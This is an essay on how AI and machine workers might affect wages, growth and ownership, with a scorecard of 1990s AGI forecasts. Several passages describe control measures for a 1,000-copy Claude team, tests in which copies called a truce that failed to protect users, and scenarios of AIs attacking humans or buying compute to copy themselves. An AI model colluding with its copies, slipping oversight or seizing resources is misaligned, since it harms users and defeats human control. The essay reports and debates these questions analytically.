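In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) use the weak-link formula to model the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to perform every task that people can. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and machines take over the simplest first. Their references include Moravec and Yudkowsky but not Hanson.

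Return to the office, now with nine machines for its one lawyer, and suppose nobody adds more.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Lawyer's wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 9 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 100% | 10 | 1 |

At first, automation lets the lawyer concentrate on the tasks that only she can do, and her pay quadruples. Later, so few of those tasks are left that she is no longer scarce. By 90% automation, she is worth no more than one of the machines, even though a tenth of the work still requires a person. With 99 machines per worker, this would happen at 99% automation. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment in more machines.

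With the parameters that Korinek and Suh chose, the race has a clear turning point. If firms automate 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow by 2% a year in the long run. At 9% they grow by 18%, which is the maximum. At 15% the figure is down to 6%, and above 18% wages collapse. (Between 9% and 18%, wages grow more slowly than output, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. The proposition as printed has it rising to one, but the proof agrees with the shrinking share.)

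Their simulations start with machines doing 61% of tasks. When AGI arrives after 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete. When AGI arrives after five years, wages collapse after about three. Wages end at about 36% of their starting level, and output grows by 18% a year. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large batch of tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, stay low while investment catches up, and start to recover around the ninth year.

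In Hanson's model, wages fall without end because machine workers keep getting cheaper relative to other goods. In Korinek and Suh's, a machine always costs the same amount of output, so wages stop falling. Adding a fixed input, such as minerals or land, makes things worse for workers. If that input has a 10% share, wages peak after about ten years even when automation proceeds at its historical pace. Automating research can make wages rise again, since better technology raises the value of everything, including labour. Korinek and Suh did not model the two effects together, so they can't determine which effect would be stronger.

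### Paid by the computation

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) examined where wages end up if AGI exists and computing power grows without limit. He calls work such as producing energy or food a bottleneck, because the economy can't keep growing without more of it. He calls other work, such as crafts or live performance, supplementary. Machines eventually do all bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary work because automating it isn't worth the computing power.

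A worker is then worth the computing power she saves. Suppose a lawyer's hardest task takes 20 units of computing power, and each unit could produce $2,000 a year elsewhere. She earns $40,000 a year. If total computing power later grows a thousandfold, output does too, but she still earns $40,000. Supplementary work pays less than the computing power needed to replace it would cost, or firms would have automated it.

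Labour's share of income therefore shrinks to nothing, though not at once. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second and a brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. On the lower estimate for a brain, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of the world's computers. If computing power doubled every ten months, it would match that of the brains in nearly 14 years, or in 19 years on the higher estimate.

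He also proves that total wages are higher with AGI than before it, because otherwise a group of workers could move to a zone without AGI and earn their old wages there. But the earlier economy in the proof has no computing power, so the result doesn't rule out a fall in wages from today's level. Today's workers already benefit from computers that complement their labour, and they could lose that benefit. In the office with nine machines, the lawyer earns the same wage she would have had with none, which is less than a quarter of her peak wage.

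The proof also requires labour and computing power to be the only scarce inputs. Workers who own no land can't set up a zone of their own if they have to outbid machines for the land. Restrepo acknowledges this and adds that wages and land income combined would still rise, which helps landowners.

Restrepo is more cautious about growth than Hanson. In Restrepo's model, output grows as fast as computing power, or somewhat faster if machines also do research, and there is no explosion. But Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given. In Hanson's model, investors buy more computers as the economy gets richer, and leaving out this feedback removes one of the main ways an explosion could start. Restrepo cites Bostrom, and Sandberg and Bostrom on brain emulation, but not Hanson.

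### Who would own the machines?

A collapse in wages does not harm someone who owns enough capital. In Korinek and Suh's main model, one representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so nobody ends up poor. The model can be used to predict what happens to wages but not who suffers from it, a gap it shares with Hanson's equations.

Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that wealth would become more concentrated, and he and Gabriel Zucman claimed that capital already substitutes easily for labour. Trammell and Korinek accept the many estimates that contradict the claim about substitution, but they think AI may cause the concentration Piketty predicted. People who live on wages currently save less than people who live on capital, so ownership could become more unequal as income moves from wages to capital. Other economists have studied the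 case in which retirees hold most of the capital and spend it rather than pass it on, which would slow investment.

The proposed remedies differ mainly in whether they share the output or restrict the machines. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource like land and distributing the returns. Patrick Francois, commenting on the chapter by Aghion and colleagues, likewise expected successful societies to redistribute income from owners of the key inputs to people who own only their labour.

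In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would begin to limit automation around year 14. Wages would then keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all the output it could have had. Hanson's 1994 advice to tax uploads rather than forbid them looks better the longer the restriction lasts, provided that people without capital have enough political power to get their share of the tax revenue.

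## Do the arguments hold for AI that is not copied from a human brain?

Nobody has made an upload. The machines that now do human work are trained neural networks, whose developers adjust huge numbers of internal values, called weights, until the outputs are useful. The growth equations apply equally to uploads and trained networks, because they represent a machine worker only as a unit of labour. The 1994 argument is more specific to uploads, because it involves a person deciding whether to be copied.

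Hanson acknowledged at the time that the upload era would end once human-level AI ran on competitively priced hardware, and that many of the consequences he had described might then no longer apply. He recommended owning things besides one's labour whether uploads or AI came first. He also thought that the computers of 1994 might be powerful enough to run a slow AI contract lawyer, if anyone had known how to program one.

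### Six premises

| Premise about uploads | Trained models in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying is fast and cheap, and a copy needs no schooling | True. A developer can run the same weights on as many computers as it can get. |
| Many copies share one training cost | True, and one training run prepares a model for many trades at once. |
| A worker refuses to be copied below some minimum income | False. A model has no say in whether another copy runs. |
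| Workers have human motives | Partly true. Models learn from human writing, but developers then train them further. |
| Copies own themselves, borrow money and keep what is left of their pay | False. Developers own the models and collect the revenue. |
| Lenders choose which minds to copy | Partly true. Developers and buyers choose, but they don't choose among existing people. |

The first two premises are enough to tie wages to the cost of computing, provided that the machines can do the whole job. They also imply a workforce that grows as fast as the supply of computers. Joe Jenkins doubted the growth model because minds might refuse to have thousands of copies. That doubt doesn't apply to trained models, though developers or governments could still restrict copying.

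The wage floor is different for a trained model. In the invented law trade, Ann wanted $20,000 a year above the cost of a copy, and only competition from Beth's copies removed that premium. A trained model has no equivalent premium, so wages can fall to the cost of running it without any selection for workers who will accept less. But Hanson's reassurance about uploads, that each copy agreed to exist because it expected a life worth living, does not apply to a trained model.

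His forecast about human values depends on starting with real people, whose inherited differences give selection something to act on. The continuity of persons also depends on this, because an upload remembers its life before the copying and may care whether it survives as a backup. Some of the economics relies on that continuity, since a lender can hold a family of copies to a promise only if the copies accept it as their own. An AI model's weights normally stay the same while it works, so a copy can pass on what it learns on the job only through notes or through data that developers use in later training.

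### A thousand copies and one theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In September 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). The work took 11 days and included 29,500 intermediate theorems. Dozens of copies of Claude took part, with direction from one researcher.

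Anthropic later repeated the task with 1,000 copies of an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. Martin and colleagues (2026) report in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that one copy led the other 999 and no researcher directed them. The team finished in 28.7 hours, and its proof was one-seventh as long as the earlier one. The earlier run used roughly 6 billion output tokens (words or parts of words), and this run used about a third as many.

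The second team was faster partly because of the extra copies, but it also ran a newer model and began with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first run. Still, the experiment shows that a company can assemble a thousand trained specialists for a job lasting little more than a day, something that in 1994 seemed possible only with uploads.

Identical workers still had to be organised. In early attempts at the September proof, copies lost track of what the others had done and stopped collaborating effectively. When Anthropic ran teams of about 100 on a single machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because they ran out of memory, disk space or processors. In the larger team, each copy had its own virtual machine and used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. The difficulty was mostly keeping records, whereas Hanson had objected to Shulman's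 superorganisms on the grounds that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups.

The team also needed supervision. No copy had internet access, a separate program checked each command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. Such supervision adds to the cost of a machine worker, as guards add to the cost of a slave, though software can do much of it.

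None of the Claude copies negotiated terms for its work. In a post on its engineering site, Anthropic describes an earlier setup that restarted Claude in an endless loop with an instruction to keep going until the work was perfect. An engineer remarked that Claude "has no choice" about continuing. One copy accidentally ended its own loop by typing a command that shut down the program running it.

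### What an hour of machine work costs

Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, reports that Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (the text a model reads) and $40 per million output tokens (the text it writes). OpenAI charged $10 and $50 for its rival GPT-6 Astra. At $40 per million, an outside customer would pay about $80,000 for the 2 billion tokens that the thousand copies wrote. That is about $2.80 per hour that each copy ran, or $24,000 for a copy working nonstop for a year.

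The text that the copies read would cost extra. Rereading text that the system has recently processed is cheap, at 20 cents per million tokens. If each copy reread 100 such tokens for every one it wrote, the bill would rise to $120,000 and the hourly cost to about $4.20. Both figures are based on list prices, which may include profit and part of the cost of training.

Suppose that a copy needs ten hours to do what a lawyer does in one. If the copy costs $2.80 an hour, a client can replace an hour of her work for $28, and she can't charge much more than that for anything the copies do equally well. If the price halves, or the model gets twice as much done in an hour, her limit falls to $14. Restrepo and others derived this result formally, and it requires no assumption about what the copies want. But as long as some of her work still requires a person, cheap copies may complement her and raise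 her pay.

Customers can also buy speed. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen 2026) describes a fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly at twice the price per token. In this mode, the Fermat run would have cost about $160,000 in output and taken at least eleven and a half hours, or longer if the copies had to wait for Lean to check their work. Hanson expected speed to be worth little to uploads with slow colleagues. A team of only copies has no slow human colleagues, but it still has to wait for other software.

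The price of AI work can stay above the cost of running a model because developers need to recover their training costs. If training costs $1 billion and customers buy a billion hours of work, each hour has to bring in $1 more than the cost of running the model. A second developer with an equally good model has a reason to accept less, because it has already paid for training and gains from any price above its running cost. Developers therefore compete on price much as families of uploads would in Hanson's account. Forlini describes professionals as quick to switch to a cheaper model if it performs as well. But few developers are at the frontier, and their profits could last much longer than those of one upload family among many.

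### Training in place of selection

Developers of trained models can reward the behaviour they want and adjust the weights directly, so they don't have to search for people with extreme and pliable values, as Hanson's lenders would. Trained models therefore have no counterpart to the few unusual volunteers whose outlook Hanson expected to spread through the upload economy. Their values depend instead on the preferences of a company's staff, the instructions it gives its raters and the text it uses for training.

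Buyers then decide which models get the most work. The philosopher Maarten Boudry compares this to breeding dogs, in a passage that a commenter quotes below a copy of Hanson's post *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). Breeders rarely let a dog that attacks people reproduce, and companies hurry to correct a chatbot that encourages suicide. Boudry's test of domestication is whether humans control reproduction. AI systems pass because people decide which ones to develop and release, while house cats pass only partly because many choose their own mates.

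The comparison with dog breeding fails in several ways. A breeder usually notices when a dog bites, but buyers can miss a model's faults. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) discusses tests in which Anthropic gave three identical copies of Claude contradictory tasks on a shared server. As the title indicates, a truce among the copies did not protect their users.

Uploads and trained models also differ in who keeps the money they earn. A successful upload family keeps its wealth and spends it on more copies with the same values. When a trained model sells well, its developer gets the money and may spend it on a successor with quite different training. Exact copies of one version share the same values, but the next version will have them only if the developer preserves them. Selection may therefore be stronger among developers than among models, since a company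 that makes money can keep training new models its own way.

### Hanson on artificial descendants

Hanson still gives talks on the upload scenario, including one at a Foresight Institute event in 2026, but his recent writing covers AI of every kind. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a post in which he expects a change within a few centuries, after which the economy may double every few months or faster. He names brain emulations and "more alien forms" of AI as possible causes. This is milder than his 2000 forecast of a doubling time of weeks or days.

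In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argued that people should free their artificial descendants to adapt and choose what they become. A passage reproduced in *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) calls future human-level AIs "literally our descendants" and describes fighting them as an evolutionary mistake, because natural selection favours instincts that help one's descendants, however strange those descendants are. The post rightly disputes this. AIs inherit our writing and perhaps some of our habits, but none of our genes, so genetic selection can't have favoured helping them. Even if it had, nobody would be obliged to approve of the result.

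Two years later, Hanson reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that training doesn't determine what an AI will want once it is powerful, just as it would have been hard to foresee from evolution that people would like ice cream or sex with contraception. They also argue that most of the things an AI might want would lead it to kill us. Hanson objected that the same argument would apply equally to any descendants who change through selection or training, including biological ones. He doubted that joy is rare among possible minds or that training allows no predictions at all. He also thought that people might have a long time to watch what AIs do and reward the behaviour they like.

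Readers of the copied post disagreed about how predictable such tastes are. Falk Lieder argued that a taste for artificial sweetener was foreseeable, because a simple detector for sugar will respond to anything similar enough. Erich Grunewald replied that the argument works for sweetener but not for peacocks' tails, poetry or monasticism.

Hanson's comparison with future generations is a useful reply to anyone who treats every change in values as a catastrophe, but it is weaker as a defence of trained AI. Children share a brain design with their parents, which limits how far they are likely to differ, and uploads would share it too, at least at first. *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* objects that Hanson expects AIs to start out somewhat human-like, while present systems and their training are far from human-like. Hanson thinks human culture already makes people nearly as pliable as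 AIs. Much of the disagreement depends on whether he is right, and nobody has a good way to measure this.

### Wages and property for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) propose giving AI systems some of the independence that Hanson's uploads had. They argue that humans and advanced AIs would by default face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. They would let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Their purpose is to protect humans, not AIs, and they argue that a right not to be needlessly harmed would have little effect.

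Suppose, using invented numbers, that peace is worth 3 to each side and war is worth 1. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and leaves it with nothing. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If trade adds 2 to the value of peace for each side, peace is worth 5 and neither side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. If trade adds only 0.5, peace is worth 3.5 and each side again does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

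The outcome thus depends on how much humans have to offer. AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview, discusses comparative advantage as one objection. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it does relatively well. But an AI able to take the land and power that humans use could do that instead of trading. Taking those resources may be worth more to the AI than trade once human work sells for little more than the computing it saves.

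Another difficulty is that a right to keep its wages may give a copy almost nothing to lose in a war. By Hanson's wage argument, copies that compete freely each earn about what they cost to run. A copy that costs $2.80 an hour and earns $3 can save 20 cents an hour, but only until someone starts enough extra copies to push the wage down to $2.80. The AIs would have much more to lose if they owned capital or if a family of copies limited its own numbers.

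Another question in the interview is whether companies could profitably make AIs with rights. They could if a model started out owing the cost of its training, as Hanson's copies do for their hardware. A $1 billion debt would be $1 million per copy if 1,000 copies shared it, but only $1,000 per copy if a million did. The law would have to specify whether the debtor is a copy, a team or the model itself. For uploads, Hanson had suggested holding every copy responsible for what any of them did and letting families insure against it. That would be harsh on helpers that exist for 28.7 hours and never meet most of the other copies.

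Retraining creates a deeper problem for contracts between an AI and its developer. A company that can adjust a model's weights may be able to train it to hand over all its earnings willingly. A right to property would probably be worth little without some protection against retraining, but developers also use retraining to correct dangerous behaviour.

Salib and Goldstein's 2026 article in the Virginia Law Review again limits the proposal to basic private-law rights. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* makes an economic case for the same kind of rights and compares the possible gains in living standards to those of the Industrial Revolution. In Hanson's growth model, who owns the machines makes no difference to growth, so the model gives no reason to expect those gains to depend on the rights. Rights might still help if AIs work better when they can keep part of what they earn,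 but there is little evidence yet that they do.

An AI that could own property could also control its own reproduction, by using its money to rent computers and run more copies of itself. By Boudry's test, it would then no longer be domesticated. Unless the law limited what AIs could buy, the models that spent most effectively on copying themselves would become more common, whatever developers and buyers preferred.

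## How have the forecasts turned out so far?

Nobody can yet test most of Hanson's predictions about copied minds. *If Uploads Come First* doesn't date any of its predictions. It argues that wages will fall to subsistence if people can copy minds cheaply, and the growth model gives 45% growth if machines can do every job. Neither condition holds, so neither ordinary growth today nor a drop in employment in a few trades tests the model. Hanson also expected wages to rise, perhaps for a long time, while computers did only a small share of jobs. Rising wages since 1998 fit that expectation, but they fit equally well with the view that machines will always complement workers.

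Other claims include a date, or at least the order of two events. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected cheap computers to be as powerful as a human brain in the 2020s. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a version of the essay discussed at the 1998 symposium, expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. The table shows how these and six other claims stood in December 2026.

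| Claim | Source | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads come before human-level AI | Hanson, 1994 | Designed AI does much paid work; nobody has uploaded a person | Looks wrong |
| Brain-equivalent computers for about $1,000 in the 2020s | Moravec, 1998 | A $999 graphics card passed his figure for speed in 2024, with far too little memory | Right on speed, wrong on memory |
| Computer prices halve every two years | Hanson, 1998 | Every 1.7 years for recent AI chips, about 2.5 for earlier graphics chips | Roughly right |
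| Output starts doubling every one to two years, median date about 2025 | Hanson, 1998 | At 2026's growth rate, output doubles in 23 years | Has not happened |
| The industrial growth mode dominates by 2020 | Hanson, 2000 | Growth of 3.5% in 2025, where the curve implies more than 5.5% | Looks wrong |
| Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Vinge, 1993 | AI beats experts in some fields but not in all | Open |
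| Singularity in 2005 | Yudkowsky, 1998 | Nothing of the kind | Target missed |
| Programmers lose their jobs before janitors | Hanson, 1994 | AI writes much of the code at leading AI companies; no machine does a janitor's whole job | Right so far |

Three of the eight are not quite forecasts. Hanson introduced the order in which uploads and AI would arrive as a "what if", although he added that the scenario seemed "rather likely". He assumed the fall in computer prices to run his model. Yudkowsky had "Singularity 2005" on his T-shirts but called 2005 a target date, and his actual guess was the same window as Vinge's.

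### How close is anyone to an upload?

An upload requires a map of one particular brain and a good rule for how each of its units behaves. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and this is still the largest complete map of an adult brain. In 2025 the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. That piece contains more cells than the fly's whole brain but is only about a five-hundredth of the mouse's brain.

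A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's. Between the mapping of the worm's brain and the fly's, the size of the largest mapped brain doubled about every four years. At that pace, the first complete map of a human brain would come a little after 2100. But a trend based on two points is very weak, and AI may well speed up the work, since much of it is tracing nerve fibres through millions of images.

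The rules for the units are further behind. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the FlyWire map to build a computer model of the whole fly brain. The model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved when a fly tastes sugar and starts to feed. But it applies one simple rule to every neuron and leaves out hormones and learning, so it is closer to the failed early attempts Hanson described than to an upload. Larger simulations don't copy any individual. In 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers simulated an entire mouse cortex, nearly 10 million neurons, but they used data from many mice, so the simulation can't contain what any one mouse has learned.

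Uploads could still come first if AI stalled for many decades just short of replacing human workers, but such a stall looks unlikely. Hanson was probably right that designing a mind by hand is extremely hard. But training neural networks turned out to be another way to avoid that problem besides uploads, because developers can do it without understanding the networks' inner workings well.

### A brain's worth of computing for $1,000

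Moravec estimated from the retina that matching a brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion computer instructions per second, and predicted that home computers would have this much power before 2030. Hardware was on course when Grace (2015) compared prices with his graph, which projected about 2.3 million MIPS for $1,000 in 2015. Grace equated 2.3 million MIPS with roughly a trillion arithmetic operations per second. By the same conversion, matching a brain would take about 43 trillion operations per second.

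In January 2024 Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 4080 Super, a $999 graphics card that can perform about 52 trillion such operations per second. The computer it needs adds to the price, but $1,000 in 1998 was worth nearly $1,900 by then. The card reaches this speed only on work that it can split into many parallel parts. Neural networks can be split this way, so the forecast was right about speed.

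Moravec also estimated that a brain stores about 100 million megabytes. Computers had always had roughly one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, and he expected that ratio to hold. The card has 16,000 megabytes, about a six-thousandth of what he thought a brain needs. The shortfall is serious because a neural network's weights have to fit in memory, and the largest models are far too big for one such card. Memory has also become a bottleneck for the wider economy, and the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) notes that the cost of memory chips is rising quickly.

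Moravec underestimated how much people would spend on AI. He thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one human when millions of real humans were available, so human-like machines would not be built until their "brains" cost about $1,000. Grace expected somebody to build one by the time it cost $1 million at the latest. Companies have spent billions. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

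The same article shows why developers were willing to spend so much. Moravec expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own, then copy the results into huge numbers of machines. Developers now do much the same with AI models, and a company that can sell millions of copies of a mind's work has good reason to pay far more than $1,000 for the first.

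In his 1998 growth model, Hanson assumed that the price of computers would halve every two years, and this has held up well for 28 years. Epoch AI found that the performance of AI chips per dollar, adjusted for inflation, rose by about 49% a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, so the price of a given amount of computing halved every 1.7 years. That period is short, and Epoch's earlier study of 470 graphics processors sold between 2006 and 2021 found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. With machine workers, Hanson's formula gives economic growth of 51% a year at the recent pace and 37% at the older one, compared with his original 45%.

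Software has made machine work cheaper much faster than hardware has. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected current and past prices for running AI models on standard tests. The price of reaching a given score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year. If costs fell fivefold each year, the machine lawyer in the earlier example would be worth buying after about fifteen months instead of five and a half years.

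But a good test score doesn't show that a model can do a whole job. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that much of the recent progress on difficult tests came from using more expensive models. The newest abilities can therefore stay expensive even as the cost of older ones falls sharply.

### World output

The IMF puts world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026. Both rates are below the 4.3% that Hanson treated as normal before machine workers, and far below the 41% a year needed for output to double in two years.

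The claim about the industrial mode has held up worse than the one about 2025, because the transition it describes was supposed to be well under way by now. By Hanson's preferred curve, output should have been growing by about 5.5% a year in 2020 and gradually speeding up towards 11%. Instead, growth has slowed, and the doubling time of output has lengthened from about 15 years in the late twentieth century to 19 years after 2000 and 23 years at the current rate. Hanson's data include a correction for better and more varied goods, which adds 0.7 percentage points to growth on average. The same correction would raise growth in 2025 to a little over 4%, still well below the curve.

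The forecast date could still be right to within forty years, the size of the error in Hanson's own test on data up to 1900, but an error of that size doesn't explain why growth has slowed.

Hanson thought a new growth mode might already exist on a small scale, and AI chips are an obvious candidate. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. Performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, so spending on the chips must be growing by about 70% a year, doubling every sixteen months. That is within the one-to-two-year doubling time that Hanson forecast for the whole economy.

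Fast growth in one industry is common, however, and Hanson wrote that it almost always slows when it reaches the limits of the total economy. If spending on AI chips were 1% of world output and kept growing at 70% a year while everything else grew at 3%, it would equal the rest of the economy in about nine years. Such growth can continue only if the chips make the rest of the economy much more productive. The IMF says AI investment is already supporting demand, but it isn't yet clear whether the investment will raise productivity enough to increase supply.

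### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence so far on wages and jobs concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare workers of different ages in jobs that AI could affect a lot or a little. They allowed for changes that affected a whole firm. By mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the most exposed jobs had no such relative decline. In the team's August 2026 paper, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, employment in this young group was 19% below that of its peers.

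In the 2025 study, employment fell in jobs where people mainly used AI to automate tasks, but not in jobs where they mainly used it to assist their own work. This fits the distinction between substitutes and complements in Hanson's models. Employment also changed much more than pay. In Hanson's models, wages fall until everybody has a job, but real firms seem to keep paying similar wages and hire fewer beginners. Anyone watching only for falling wages could therefore miss early displacement.

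Studies in other countries found less effect on jobs. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI* (October 2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, but it could not detect a fall in the total number of people employed. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

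Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies ended their rapid pandemic hiring. Both changes came just before or as ChatGPT appeared, and both hit many exposed jobs. Comparing workers within the same firm removes some of this effect from the American results, but a firm may cut its junior programmers for reasons that don't apply to its junior accountants. Judging by these studies, AI has probably displaced some young workers in the United States and may have done so in France. The studies don't show employment falling across a whole economy.

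Programmers are among the workers affected. By mid-2025, employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak. Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer because uploads would lack good bodies. AI models lack them too, so his prediction works even though uploads have not been developed.

Moravec had a more general version of the idea. He compared human abilities to a landscape that advancing computers, like rising water, slowly flood. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were on the highest peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within another half century. Computers did get good at theorem proving well before hand-eye coordination. But he put social interaction too high, at least in its written form, because chatbots could converse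 fluently while robots still struggled to fold laundry.

### Vinge's warning signs

Vinge listed signs that a singularity was approaching, and some are easier to judge than the singularity itself. In 1993 he expected automation to reach higher and higher-level jobs, until only a small elite did truly productive work. In his 1998 replies, he set a stricter test by requiring persistent technological unemployment, and "not just job slots moving to new sectors". Automation has clearly reached high-level work such as programming, but the employment studies don't show the lasting unemployment he described.

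Vinge's forecast that software would turn to biological methods by 2013 at the latest was much more accurate. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of AI research soon moved to similar methods. Vinge was a little early about the extent of the change, since the most important large systems of 2013 still consisted mostly of conventional code. He also expected people to accept such software where lives depend on it, as they had long accepted working dogs. Driverless cars, which rely heavily on neural networks, now carry paying passengers.

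Vinge expected different signs if no singularity was coming. One was that hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s. Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly around 2005, but manufacturers put more processors on each chip, and performance per dollar kept improving. Another was that large software projects would keep ending in disaster, with the Y2K bug as the first famous example, but Y2K caused little damage. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers in July 2024, but Vinge had allowed that some disasters would happen even if a singularity was coming.

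Another of his signs was that the most effective research organisations would no longer be short of scientists and engineers. METR's assessment of Anthropic is some evidence of this, because AI now supplies much of the company's research labour. But AI companies still pay their best researchers many millions of dollars, which suggests that the shortage isn't over.

Vinge was less accurate about the route to superhuman intelligence. He thought it very likely that using computers to make people more intelligent would be a much easier route than AI alone, and he proposed chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers. Such teams beat computers playing alone for some years, but the best chess programs now gain almost nothing from a human partner.

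### Scoring a forecast with wide uncertainty

A median date of 2025 means an even chance that the event happens later. Someone who fully accepted Hanson's projection should therefore have given about a 50% chance to there being no jump in growth by 2025, as has turned out to be the case. Suppose a sceptic gave this outcome a 95% chance. It then favours the sceptic by 1.9 to 1. A reader who found the two equally credible in 1998 should now give the sceptic about a 66% chance of being right, which is far from refuting Hanson's projection.

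The longer growth stays ordinary, the more it counts against the projection. If growth is still ordinary in 2050, and the projection had implied a 20% chance of that while the sceptic had said 85%, the same reader should then think the sceptic 81% likely to be right. These percentages are invented because Hanson mentioned only "large uncertainties" and never said how likely he thought any other date was. A stated range would have made his projection easier to score, and possibly easier to defend.

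Vinge's forecast is hard to judge, mainly because he never said how to measure superhuman intelligence. A machine that beats every mathematician but can't manage an office might pass or fail, depending on who is judging. The dates are less of a problem. Vinge first wrote that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years, which means by 2023. He added a window of dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. The fairest test is probably the consequence Vinge cared about, progress much faster than people could achieve by themselves. By that test, his forecast is undecided, with four years left in the window.

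The forecasts can also be compared with simpler ones. A 1998 forecast that the world economy would keep growing at 3% or 4% a year has so far been more accurate than Hanson's on growth. Moravec's hardware forecast was close to a simple continuation of the trend, but it deserves some credit because major magazines and newspapers had warned in 1996 that progress in electronics might end in only a decade, and Moravec explained why he disagreed. His explanation was too optimistic in one respect, because he expected components based on quantum interference to start replacing ordinary transistors within about ten years. Manufacturers kept shrinking and redesigning transistors instead.

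By May 2000, Hanson had used two growth curves and different ways of counting doublings to produce ten sample dates for the next growth mode. They ranged from 1963 to 2162, with four between 2066 and 2075. He presented them as samples of what might happen, not as separate predictions, and the first three had already passed. But a jump at almost any time in the second half of this century would be close to one of the dates, so he should get less credit for it than if he had named a single year. The next of the ten dates is 2032.
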